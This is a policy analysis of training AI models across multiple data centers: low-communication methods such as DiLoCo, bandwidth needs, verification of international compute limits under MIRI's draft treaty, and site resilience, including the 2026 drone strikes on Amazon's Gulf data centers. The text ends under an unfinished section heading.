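In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how every weight should change to improve the model (the gradients), and apply the changes. To split this work between sites, developers normally use data parallelism, in which every site has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical.

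The chips have to wait for the averaging. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, explains that one slow part of the exchange leaves all the other GPUs idle. Idle time is very expensive in a cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so developers have mostly kept the chips close together.

Developers also split the model, giving different chips different layers or different parts of the same calculation. These chips may have to exchange results many times within one training step, so developers usually keep them at the same site.

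### Letting sites work alone for longer

Sites can also exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
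3. Each site compares its current weights with the shared weights from the last exchange.
4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and start again from the result.

For M sites, the quantity they calculate in the last step is:

average difference = (1/M) × sum over sites of (shared weights at last exchange − site's current weights)

Subtracting this from the old shared weights would be the same as averaging the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The researchers found that this produces a much better model than plain averaging.

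Sites that exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step send 1/500 as much. But their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the final model can be worse than one from ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments found only a small drop in performance with up to 500 steps between exchanges. The drop grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5, and a rough extrapolation to 10,000 gives a factor of six. A company with three campuses would therefore lose much less performance than a network of volunteers.

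The first version of DiLoCo sent all the weights at once, so the connection was idle for most of the run and overloaded during each transfer. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids this by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them at different times while the chips keep computing.

Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets fast sites train without waiting for slow ones. A central program waits briefly for late updates, then combines the ones it has received, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. In a test on two types of Google chips with different speeds, removing the brief wait cut the average score on image tasks from 37.0 to 25.7. The program can also leave out a site that has stopped responding, which helps a run survive failures.

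*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the exchange further by letting the copies of the model differ slightly afterward. In its experiments, training progressed about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly worse, and the chips spent less time waiting.

### How much bandwidth a run needs

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the usual word for weights when counting them) and each takes up two bytes. Then:

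data per exchange = 10^12 parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits

The required bandwidth depends on how many training steps pass between exchanges. The table assumes that each step takes ten seconds. It includes an interval of 24 steps because Google used that interval in its Decoupled DiLoCo experiments.

| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth | Bandwidth if chips wait and may lose only 5% |
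|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbit/s | 32 Tbit/s |
| 24 | 4 minutes | 67 Gbit/s | 1.3 Tbit/s |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 3.2 Gbit/s | 64 Gbit/s |

The average bandwidth is enough only if the chips can keep computing while the data moves. If they have to stop, each exchange would take ten seconds over a 1.6 Tbit/s connection, doubling the length of the run. The last column shows the bandwidth needed to keep the delay to 5%.

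The calculation also assumes that each connection carries the model once in each direction. A central server that collects updates from many sites would need more bandwidth. Compressing each number to four bits would cut the traffic to a quarter, while a larger model would increase it in proportion to its size. The table leaves out network faults and the loss of quality from exchanging less often, so 500 steps is not necessarily the best choice, even though it needs the least bandwidth.

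Companies can buy connections fast enough for the first row, at least over short distances. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a 136 Tbit/s link over 83 km of fiber, which could send the 16 terabits in about 0.12 seconds. An ordinary 10 Gbit/s business connection would take 27 minutes.

Signal delay is a much smaller problem. Even between Texas and Abu Dhabi, roughly 13,000 km apart, a round trip on a direct cable would take 130 milliseconds, or 1.3% of a ten-second step. But if the sites split individual calculations and had to wait for 1,000 round trips per step, the delay would add more than two minutes to each step. Data parallelism therefore works over long distances, while finer ways of dividing the work mostly don't.

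### A design for ten gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies the same reasoning to a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 100 times the size of Grok 4's and far larger than any so far. Its detailed design has 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fiber network, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would have about 3.7 million GPUs and could complete the run in about 100 days.

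The researchers assumed that the sites would synchronize at every step, which is harder than using DiLoCo. They considered a 72-trillion-parameter model with steps of about five seconds, and allowed 250 milliseconds for each exchange so that the run would take at most 5% longer. With a connection of 6,000 Tbit/s between neighboring sites, an exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, including only 24 milliseconds of signal delay.

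Each of these connections would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for installing the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, excluding AI chips.

The design's least certain assumption is the length of a step. For steps to last five seconds, the cluster would have to process batches of 1.1 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Beyond some size, larger batches bring little benefit, and Epoch AI estimated that limit by extrapolating. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the true limit were a tenth of the estimate, each step would take half a second, and the same exchanges could lengthen the run by nearly half. The developer could reduce this delay by computing during the exchange or by using a method like DiLoCo.

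Epoch AI concludes that such a run is feasible, but that companies will prefer large single campuses as long as they can get the power. A single campus needs fewer permits, has fewer connections that can fail, and lets the developer use training methods that need more communication. The main reason to spread out is electricity. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts. If that is right, a shortage of power in any one place will do little to slow the growth of training runs.

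### Training over the internet

Epoch AI's later analysis, from December 2025, instead considers thousands of small data centers or individuals pooling their computers over the internet. A typical home connection uploads about 60 Mbit/s. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if the computers synchronized at every step. Streaming DiLoCo with four-bit numbers reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. Pluralis Research, another startup, splits the model among participants so that none needs enough memory for all of it, and compresses the data passing between layers by a factor of up to 100.

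Fairly simple methods were enough to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The computers worked independently for about 38 minutes between seven-minute synchronizations, so communication took up roughly 16% of the run. On benchmarks, the model did about as well as a conventionally trained one from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

Epoch AI thinks that slow connections won't prevent much larger decentralized runs, but that the projects will struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier data center. The largest completed decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. The compute used in decentralized runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half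 years.

Decentralized training networks probably can't keep growing at their current rate for long enough to catch up with frontier training runs. Epoch AI compared them with the Bitcoin network and Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. It estimated that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Large companies have little reason to join, since they can build data centers that do the same work more efficiently.

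Some parts of training are easier to spread across sites than others. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Computers that only produce attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each update. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers this way, and producing attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. Epoch AI expects much of a future 10-gigawatt cluster to do this kind of work or to generate training data. A developer might therefore use distant sites for a large share of a run and keep the tightly synchronized part at one campus.

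### What developers have demonstrated

Some of the training runs known to have crossed sites produced frontier models, but the companies have said little about how far apart the sites were. The other known runs have well-described distances and connections, but they produced much smaller models.

| Run or test | Size | Separation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, Google | Frontier model | Multiple sites, distances undisclosed | Released as a product |
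| GPT-4.5, OpenAI | Frontier model | Multiple data centers, distances undisclosed | Released as a product |
| Nvidia test, described by Epoch AI | 340 billion parameters | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | Tested data parallelism between the two |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, Google | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions, 2–5 Gbit/s connections | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
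| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters | Different continents | About 16% of time spent synchronizing |

Google's four-region test is the best evidence that ordinary connections between data centers can support joint training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a simulation with eight data centers, in which the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism. In real training experiments, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with the usual method.

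This result looks better than the loss Epoch AI reported for eight participants, but both findings can be right. Benchmark averages are coarse and can hide a moderate loss of efficiency. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger.

The evidence for this covered only models of up to 9 billion parameters. One of the longest experiments trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that took 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of Grok 4's training compute. A trillion-parameter model would also strain the connections much more, since sending one copy at 2 to 5 Gbit/s would take between 53 minutes and 2.2 hours.

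### Which frontier developers train across sites

Google has the longest public record of spreading training runs across sites. *Gemini*, the paper that introduced its first Gemini models, describes training the Ultra version on chips in multiple data centers. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, confirmed this in DCD's *Training Gemini* but would not say how many locations were used. Epoch AI says Google split the Gemini 2.5 run among several nearby buildings.

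Google's linked sites are probably fairly close together. A presentation by Kryś and colleagues uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that the ones in Iowa and Nebraska span about 100 km. *Data Centers 2026* (datacenterrichness, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis ranks Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, as the two largest AI sites.

Google can now connect more than one million of its TPU chips at multiple sites into one training cluster, compared with 134,000 in a single data center, according to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026). These figures describe the network's capacity, and Vahdat and Lohmeyer don't name a model that used a million chips.

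*Multicluster training*, a collection of company statements, reports that OpenAI has confirmed it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. It also quotes a paper OpenAI co-wrote that mentions jobs using "multiple datacenters in the same grid". One American grid can cover many states, so this doesn't narrow down the distance between sites much.

Microsoft has connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber and intends them to work on the same training jobs. The campuses are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's network for linking AI sites supports up to 400 Tbit/s. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a likely user of the Atlanta campus, so OpenAI may be training across this distance, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't name any model trained at both sites.

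A developer's use of several campuses is not evidence that it spreads a single training run across them. Anthropic, for instance, uses both New Carlisle and Colossus 2, but it could run separate jobs at each or use one to serve customers.

A developer that has one of the newest campuses to itself can still do a very large training run in one place. At 30% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 8 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, about 15 times as many as training Grok 4 took. This is hard to reconcile with Russinovich's argument that the largest models now need more than one data center. Developers have more reason to connect campuses if they share them with other customers or want to finish sooner. Equipment makers expect demand for such connections to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing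 routers, chips and optical links for what the industry calls "scale-across" networking.

### Which separations are practical

Sites up to about 100 km apart can work as one cluster that synchronizes at every training step, and Google has probably trained frontier models this way. At about 1,000 km, the same approach looks practical for a company that can afford dedicated fiber. Microsoft has built a connection of about that length, and Nvidia has tested a large model over a similar distance, but neither has shown a complete frontier training run at that range.

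Linking sites across an ocean costs more. If computation pauses during each exchange, keeping delays to 5% would take 32 Tbit/s for the trillion-parameter example, about a sixth of the MAREA cable's total capacity. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 30 such cables. If the sites instead exchange data every 24 steps and keep computing in the meantime, the trillion-parameter model needs only 67 Gbit/s, which should be much easier to obtain. But nobody has shown publicly that this works for a frontier model, and an efficiency loss that hardly matters in a small experiment could cost a great deal in a run that occupies a gigawatt campus for months.

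Two large campuses in the same country could be one training cluster if enough fiber connects them, even if they are in different states. A developer planning a second campus on another continent should make sure it is useful for separate jobs, reinforcement learning, or serving customers, in case joint training proves too inefficient.

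## Whether fewer or more sites make verification easier

Verification is generally easier when AI chips are in a few large sites, because inspectors can stay at every site and outsiders can see the buildings. If a developer splits a training run between two campuses, inspectors have to check both. The number of countries also matters, because if all the sites are in one country, a single government can expel all the inspectors.

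### What concentration makes easier

An inspectorate with ten sites can keep people and cameras at each one all year. With a thousand, it would have to rotate its staff, and most sites would have no inspector on most days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, including those not used for AI. IAEA inspectors already work at about 1,300 nuclear facilities, roughly the number of sites a 10-megawatt rule would cover at the high end of that estimate. A 0.1-megawatt rule could cover 8 to 23 times as many sites as the IAEA does.

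Large sites are also easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most unconcealed facilities of at least about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Part of their evidence is a test of a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four of those, so the cutoff is approximate.

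Concentration also gives inspectors a clear baseline. If every large group of chips must be at a listed address, an unlisted cluster is a violation whatever it was computing. Without such a list, inspectors who found a cluster would still have to show that someone had used it for a forbidden run.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that most AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centers, which is a favorable starting point for verification. Barnett, a MIRI researcher, expects chips to spread more widely unless governments intervene, and warns that the spread might be effectively irreversible. A government that is unsure whether it will ever want to restrict AI training therefore has some reason to favor concentration now, because allowing chips to disperse later is much easier than reversing their dispersal.

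All of this helps most with declared sites. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of those elsewhere, the system's overall detection rate is close to 30%. Putting the declared chips in fewer buildings might raise the rate at declared sites to 99%, but the overall rate would still be close to 30%.

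### MIRI's plan to consolidate chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for concentrating chips. This draft treaty, written by researchers at MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. To make these limits enforceable, each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100e into facilities that it declares to an international technical body.

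Most of the computing power could stay where it is, because large data centers could keep their locations and owners once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft forbids a country to keep chips in "so many different locations" that inspectors can't monitor them all, but it sets no maximum number of sites. The technical body could demand further consolidation.

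The proposed monitoring would start with the largest clusters. It would begin on the first day for those above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Reaching the rest would take about two years. Since a small number of large clusters contain most of the chips, inspectors would be monitoring most of the world's compute long before they had found most of the clusters.

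Scher and colleagues give several reasons for choosing 16 H100e as the limit:

- At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An owner could reach the level that requires approval, but would need great patience to reach the banned one.
- Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the limit by accident.
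- Smaller clusters are harder to find. The authors think that finding 100,000 chips in one place is easy and 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult.

They also argue that when chips are concentrated, governments can more easily watch them, and disable them if a country breaks the agreement. But this concentration also makes a large site a better target for an attacker.

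The objection that a limit of 16 H100s is far too low is mostly an objection to the treaty's ceiling on training compute, which is 500 times lower than the compute used to train Grok 4. At the assumed speed, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training, and 64 would need 250. Models of that size have not caused a catastrophe, so a ban on privately owning 64 chips looks excessive, but 64 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling in six months. The ceiling is low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount. On the estimate used to justify the ceiling, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would make up a factor of 500 in less than six years.

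Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which would both ban training above 10^27 operations. *A Narrow Path* would require licenses for clusters of roughly 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* for clusters of roughly 1,000. A thousand H100s would need about 32 years to reach 10^27 operations but only 12 days to reach 10^24, so a cluster-size limit that suits one ceiling on training compute can be useless for another.

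The more serious problem for an inspectorate is that a limit of 16 H100e may be too low to enforce. One rack at Abilene provides about 180 H100e, eleven times the limit, and satellites can't reliably find a single rack. The paper acknowledges that the limit will be challenging. Its plan relies on sales records and domestic police work to find the smallest clusters, so a foreign government would have to trust the host government to search thoroughly.

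### How many visits are enough

Suppose inspectors choose *m* of *N* declared sites at random, and *d* of the sites are in violation. The chance that they visit at least one violator is:

1 − C(N − d, m) ÷ C(N, m)

Here C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m sites out of N, and the fraction is the share of those choices that miss every violator. The IAEA similarly bases its sample sizes for nuclear inspections on the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. It calculates them with a simpler approximation, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact formula would reduce a sample by at most three items.

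MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. These would follow up on suspicions, but the formula can show what 20 random visits would achieve.

| Declared sites | Sites in violation | Visits | Chance of visiting a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 (two per site) | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 68% |
| 100 | 5 | 37 | 91% |
| 200 | 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 1 | 180 | 90% |

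With 20 visits, inspectors can visit each of ten sites twice. If there were 200 sites, they would need 180 visits to have a 90% chance of reaching the one violator. Repeat visits help because a visit doesn't always expose a violation. If a visit to the violating site exposes the violation half the time, visiting each of ten sites twice would catch the violator with 75% probability, while visiting 20 of 200 sites once each would do so with 5% probability.

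The 10% figure makes dispersal look worse than it often is. When a country divides the same chips among more sites, each site has fewer, so a violation of a given size has to involve more sites. Suppose a country has a million H100e and a forbidden run needs 50,000. With 20 equal sites, the run fills one, and 20 visits are sure to reach it. With 100 sites, the run fills five, and 20 visits have a 68% chance of reaching at least one of them. With 200 sites, the run fills ten, and the chance is 66%. The chance stays above 64% however finely the country divides its chips.

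Verification becomes much harder once there are too many sites for inspectors to visit them all, but adding more sites after that makes little difference. This assumes that inspectors at a small site would recognize its work as part of a larger run, which is harder than spotting the whole run in one place. It also assumes that all of the chips are at declared sites.

Inspectors can improve their chances of finding a violation by gathering information before they travel. Suppose one of 200 sites is in violation. If inspectors used electricity records, satellite images and tips to rule out 175 of the others, 20 visits to the remaining 25 would have an 80% chance of including the one in violation. Without that information, they would need to visit 160 sites at random to have the same chance.

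Inspectors could also sample chips instead of sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a future world with 2.5 billion suitable chips, in which a serious violation would use 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of catching it. The study estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year during inventories and checks 25,000 seals. Chip inspections on this scale would be a large job but not an unprecedented one. They would take much less work if the chips were at a few sites, because an inspector who has traveled to a campus can examine a thousand chips there almost as easily as ten.

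### One country or several

Spreading chips across more sites within one country does little for verification. If American companies moved their chips from 10 domestic sites to 100, inspectors would have more places to visit but no additional government to turn to, and US officials would still decide whether they got visas.

Spreading sites across countries makes inspections somewhat less dependent on any one government. If five countries had two sites each and one country stopped cooperating, inspections could continue at the other eight sites. Authority over a single site may also be divided. At an American-run campus in Malaysia, the Malaysian government controls entry and the US government controls access to the company's records. At a campus in Texas, the US government controls both, so inspectors it turned away could not seek access through another government.

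Spreading sites across more countries requires more negotiation, because each additional host government must approve inspections, which provide the best evidence about what a site is doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Five can work without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need that country's consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need agreements about the hardware.

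Spreading sites across countries does not make one country's refusal harmless either. A country with just 1% of the world's AI compute would have about 171,000 H100e. At 40% of peak speed, these could complete a frontier-sized run of 10^26 operations in about nine days. Inspectors who still had access to the other 99% would know nothing about that run. They would still have a working organization and a group of cooperating governments with a shared interest in pressuring the country that had left. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few such countries, as long as they did not have too many chips.

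Military sites cause the same difficulty inside a cooperating country. A government may honestly count all of its commercial chips and still refuse to let a rival into a classified data center. The rival then can't tell whether the building contains a few old servers or a training cluster, even if every commercial site is open to inspection.

For verification alone, the best arrangement is probably a few large sites in each of several countries that have all agreed to inspections in advance. MIRI's plan is close to this, since it concentrates chips within countries and doesn't require moving them to a common host. Many small sites in one country would be worse in almost every respect, because inspectors would have more work and a single government could still stop the inspections.

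### Whether distributed training defeats limits on site size

A rule based only on the size of each site can miss a large training run divided among smaller sites. Kryś and colleagues warn that newer training methods make this more feasible. They also worry that a fully decentralized run might have no single place or person to act against, whereas a government can stop a run at one campus by closing the campus. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

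Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues more broadly against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If the government raises the threshold to exempt them, it misses efficient models that match last year's largest models. Ball sees distributed training as a further problem, especially for rules that require data centers to identify only their largest customers. He is not very worried that OpenAI or its main competitors will hide their compute this way, but he is worried that other developers will.

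Ball also doubted that the worst case would ever be possible. When he wrote, nobody knew how many facilities could share a run, how close they had to be, or whether different types of chips could work together. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo tests have since produced encouraging results for training across a few sites and with two types of chips, but only with small models. There is still no public example of a frontier model trained across many small sites.

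Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a reply from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even counting all of their locations together. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already record their customers' usage and could share those records with the government, which would expose a customer who split a training run among several providers. Anyone building sites in secret would also have to lay a lot of fiber between them, and people would notice the construction.

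The argument about purchases is the stronger part of this reply. Kryś and colleagues themselves stress that training with less communication doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so export controls and records of large purchases remain useful. The argument about fiber has weakened, because methods that rarely exchange data can use ordinary connections. The article notes that a shift to reinforcement learning could make distributed runs harder to notice.

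Most distributed training will probably remain easy to see. If a large company divided a ten-gigawatt run among ten linked one-gigawatt sites, as Epoch AI envisages, each site would be among the most conspicuous in the world. Inspectors would need to know that the ten were working together, but they wouldn't have to search for them.

Purchase records are less reassuring about governments and smugglers. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million with a known corporate owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Some of those may be in small, lawful, unlisted clusters, but there are too many for chip records to rule out a hidden training program.

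Distributed training therefore defeats a rule that considers each site alone, but not one that adds up everything a single owner or customer controls. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations also covers distributed training, because it applies to all the computation used to train a model, wherever it took place. Its weakness is the evidence, because according to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

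MIRI has also changed its own rule in response to the problem. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to the definition of a cluster that must be registered. A group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would now be covered even if it were below the limit on computing speed. In MIRI's simulations, a secret frontier-scale run then cost nearly twice as much and needed five times as many locations. The simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments, so the exact factors are uncertain.

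Barnett suggests lowering the size limit further if the memory rule isn't enough, but acknowledges that this would make tracking more intrusive. It would also require inspectors to find even smaller clusters, and small clusters are already the hardest to detect. Following the chips and the people who work with them is more promising than repeatedly lowering the limit.

### Keeping dispersed chips visible

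A chip registry works regardless of how many buildings house the chips. Under MIRI's draft, countries would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, and update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could remove working chips from the record by reporting them as scrap.

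New chips are the easiest to register because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies supply the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Each year of delay adds to that stock, which is an argument for starting the registry well before any limit on training.

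Site operators can report what their customers are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that cloud companies could probably use data they already collect to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. This would work equally well whether a customer's chips were in one building or 20, provided they all belonged to the same cloud company. For customers who use several companies, a government office would have to combine the reports. Operators that own their chips and have no outside customers would have to report on themselves, so their figures would need more checking.

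The EU already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity to report their energy performance. A site at that threshold could power about 600 H100e with chips like those at Abilene, and is far smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find. The reports give a regulator each site's address and annual electricity use to compare with the chip registry, but they don't show what the computers were used for.

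Forensic accounting could also help by revealing that the same source funded many purchases that may look unremarkable separately. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) includes it among its countermeasures, alongside chip tracking, whistleblowing and limits on memory and compute.

Whistleblowers are more useful when a project is spread across more sites, because more sites need more technicians, suppliers and landlords, any of whom might talk. If each person had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a violation, a project with 50 people would have about a 5% chance of exposure, and one with 1,000 people about 63%. In reality these chances aren't independent, since a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too. To reduce that fear, MIRI's draft would void confidentiality clauses that prevent reporting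 and offer asylum to informants and their families. MIRI considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest measures to adopt because it requires no new technology.

Paying informants can help too. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which already gives informants a share of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. The offer of asylum is probably worth more to people working on a secret state project, who usually can't collect such a reward and stay in their own country as a company's employees can.

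Challenge inspections let a government act on such tips. Under MIRI's draft, the host would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Twenty inspections a year would be too few to search a country at random, but could be enough to follow up the most credible reports from registries, operators and informants.

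The draft has a serious flaw, however. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. The two countries whose compliance matters most could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The other country would learn something from a veto, but not what was in the building. An agreement between rivals would work better if the country under suspicion had no vote on the inspection.

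## What could disable a site

More sites improve resilience only if they don't all fail together. Two campuses can lose electricity in the same second if they share a power grid, or close under the same government order if they are in one country. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several sites that seemed independent.

If a developer has three sites, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing at least two that year is about 1 in 3,400. Adding a 1% chance of a war that would disable all three raises this to just over 1%, about 35 times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the war, so making each building more reliable would barely reduce it.

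The table sorts threats by how many sites one event can reach. The lengths are rough judgments, based partly on the cases below.

| Event | Sites it can reach | What those sites share | Likely length of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | Part or all of one site | Power or cooling equipment | Hours to weeks |
| Fire or flood | One site, or a few close together | A building or flood plain | Months to years if it destroys the chips |
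| Grid disturbance | Dozens of sites in a region | A power grid | Hours, if the equipment survives |
| Military attack | Any site within the attacker's range | An enemy | Months to years |
| Software fault or cyberattack | Every site that depends on the software | Control software | Hours to days, if the hardware survives |
| Government order | Every site in a country, or all of one company's sites | A government | Until the government withdraws it |
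| Loss of chip supply or repair | Every site that relies on the supplier | A supplier or an export rule | Years, with little effect at first |

Equipment failures are usually the least serious threat to a site. In May 2026, a power and overheating problem hit one "availability zone" (one or more data centers that Amazon treats as a unit) in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region. Each region has at least three zones. The database company ScyllaDB (2026) replaced a few affected machines and saw no loss of data or performance. A training run is more sensitive because its chips have to work together, but the developer can restart it from a checkpoint once the equipment works again.

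### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged the third, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Amazon described structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting.

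At one of the Emirati sites, the fire department cut both grid and generator power, according to Amazon's first notices, which appear in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Backup generators are meant to keep a site running when the grid fails, but they couldn't do so here because firefighters needed the whole building without electricity.

Dozens of cloud services failed or slowed down after drones attacked AWS data centers in the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*. Amazon limited how many new virtual machines customers could start and urged them to move their work to other regions. It also warned within days that the physical damage would slow recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

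In April, AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline. Accounts of the later attacks there differ. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more drones in April, while *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) mentions cruise missiles some months after the war began.

MongoDB, a database company and Amazon customer, kept a public record of the disruption, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). It reports that MongoDB customers' databases in Bahrain were not running, and that nobody could move them to another region or restore them from backups through the usual tools. On September 3, MongoDB marked the incident as resolved to tidy up its status page, but said the problem was continuing.

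On September 15, Amazon announced that some customer data was permanently lost. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that Amazon could not recover data stored only in the Emirates zone mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two Emirates zones. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

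By then the disruption had lasted six and a half months. Amazon gave no date for restoring either region and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027, at least ten months after the first strikes.

### Why neighboring data centers failed together

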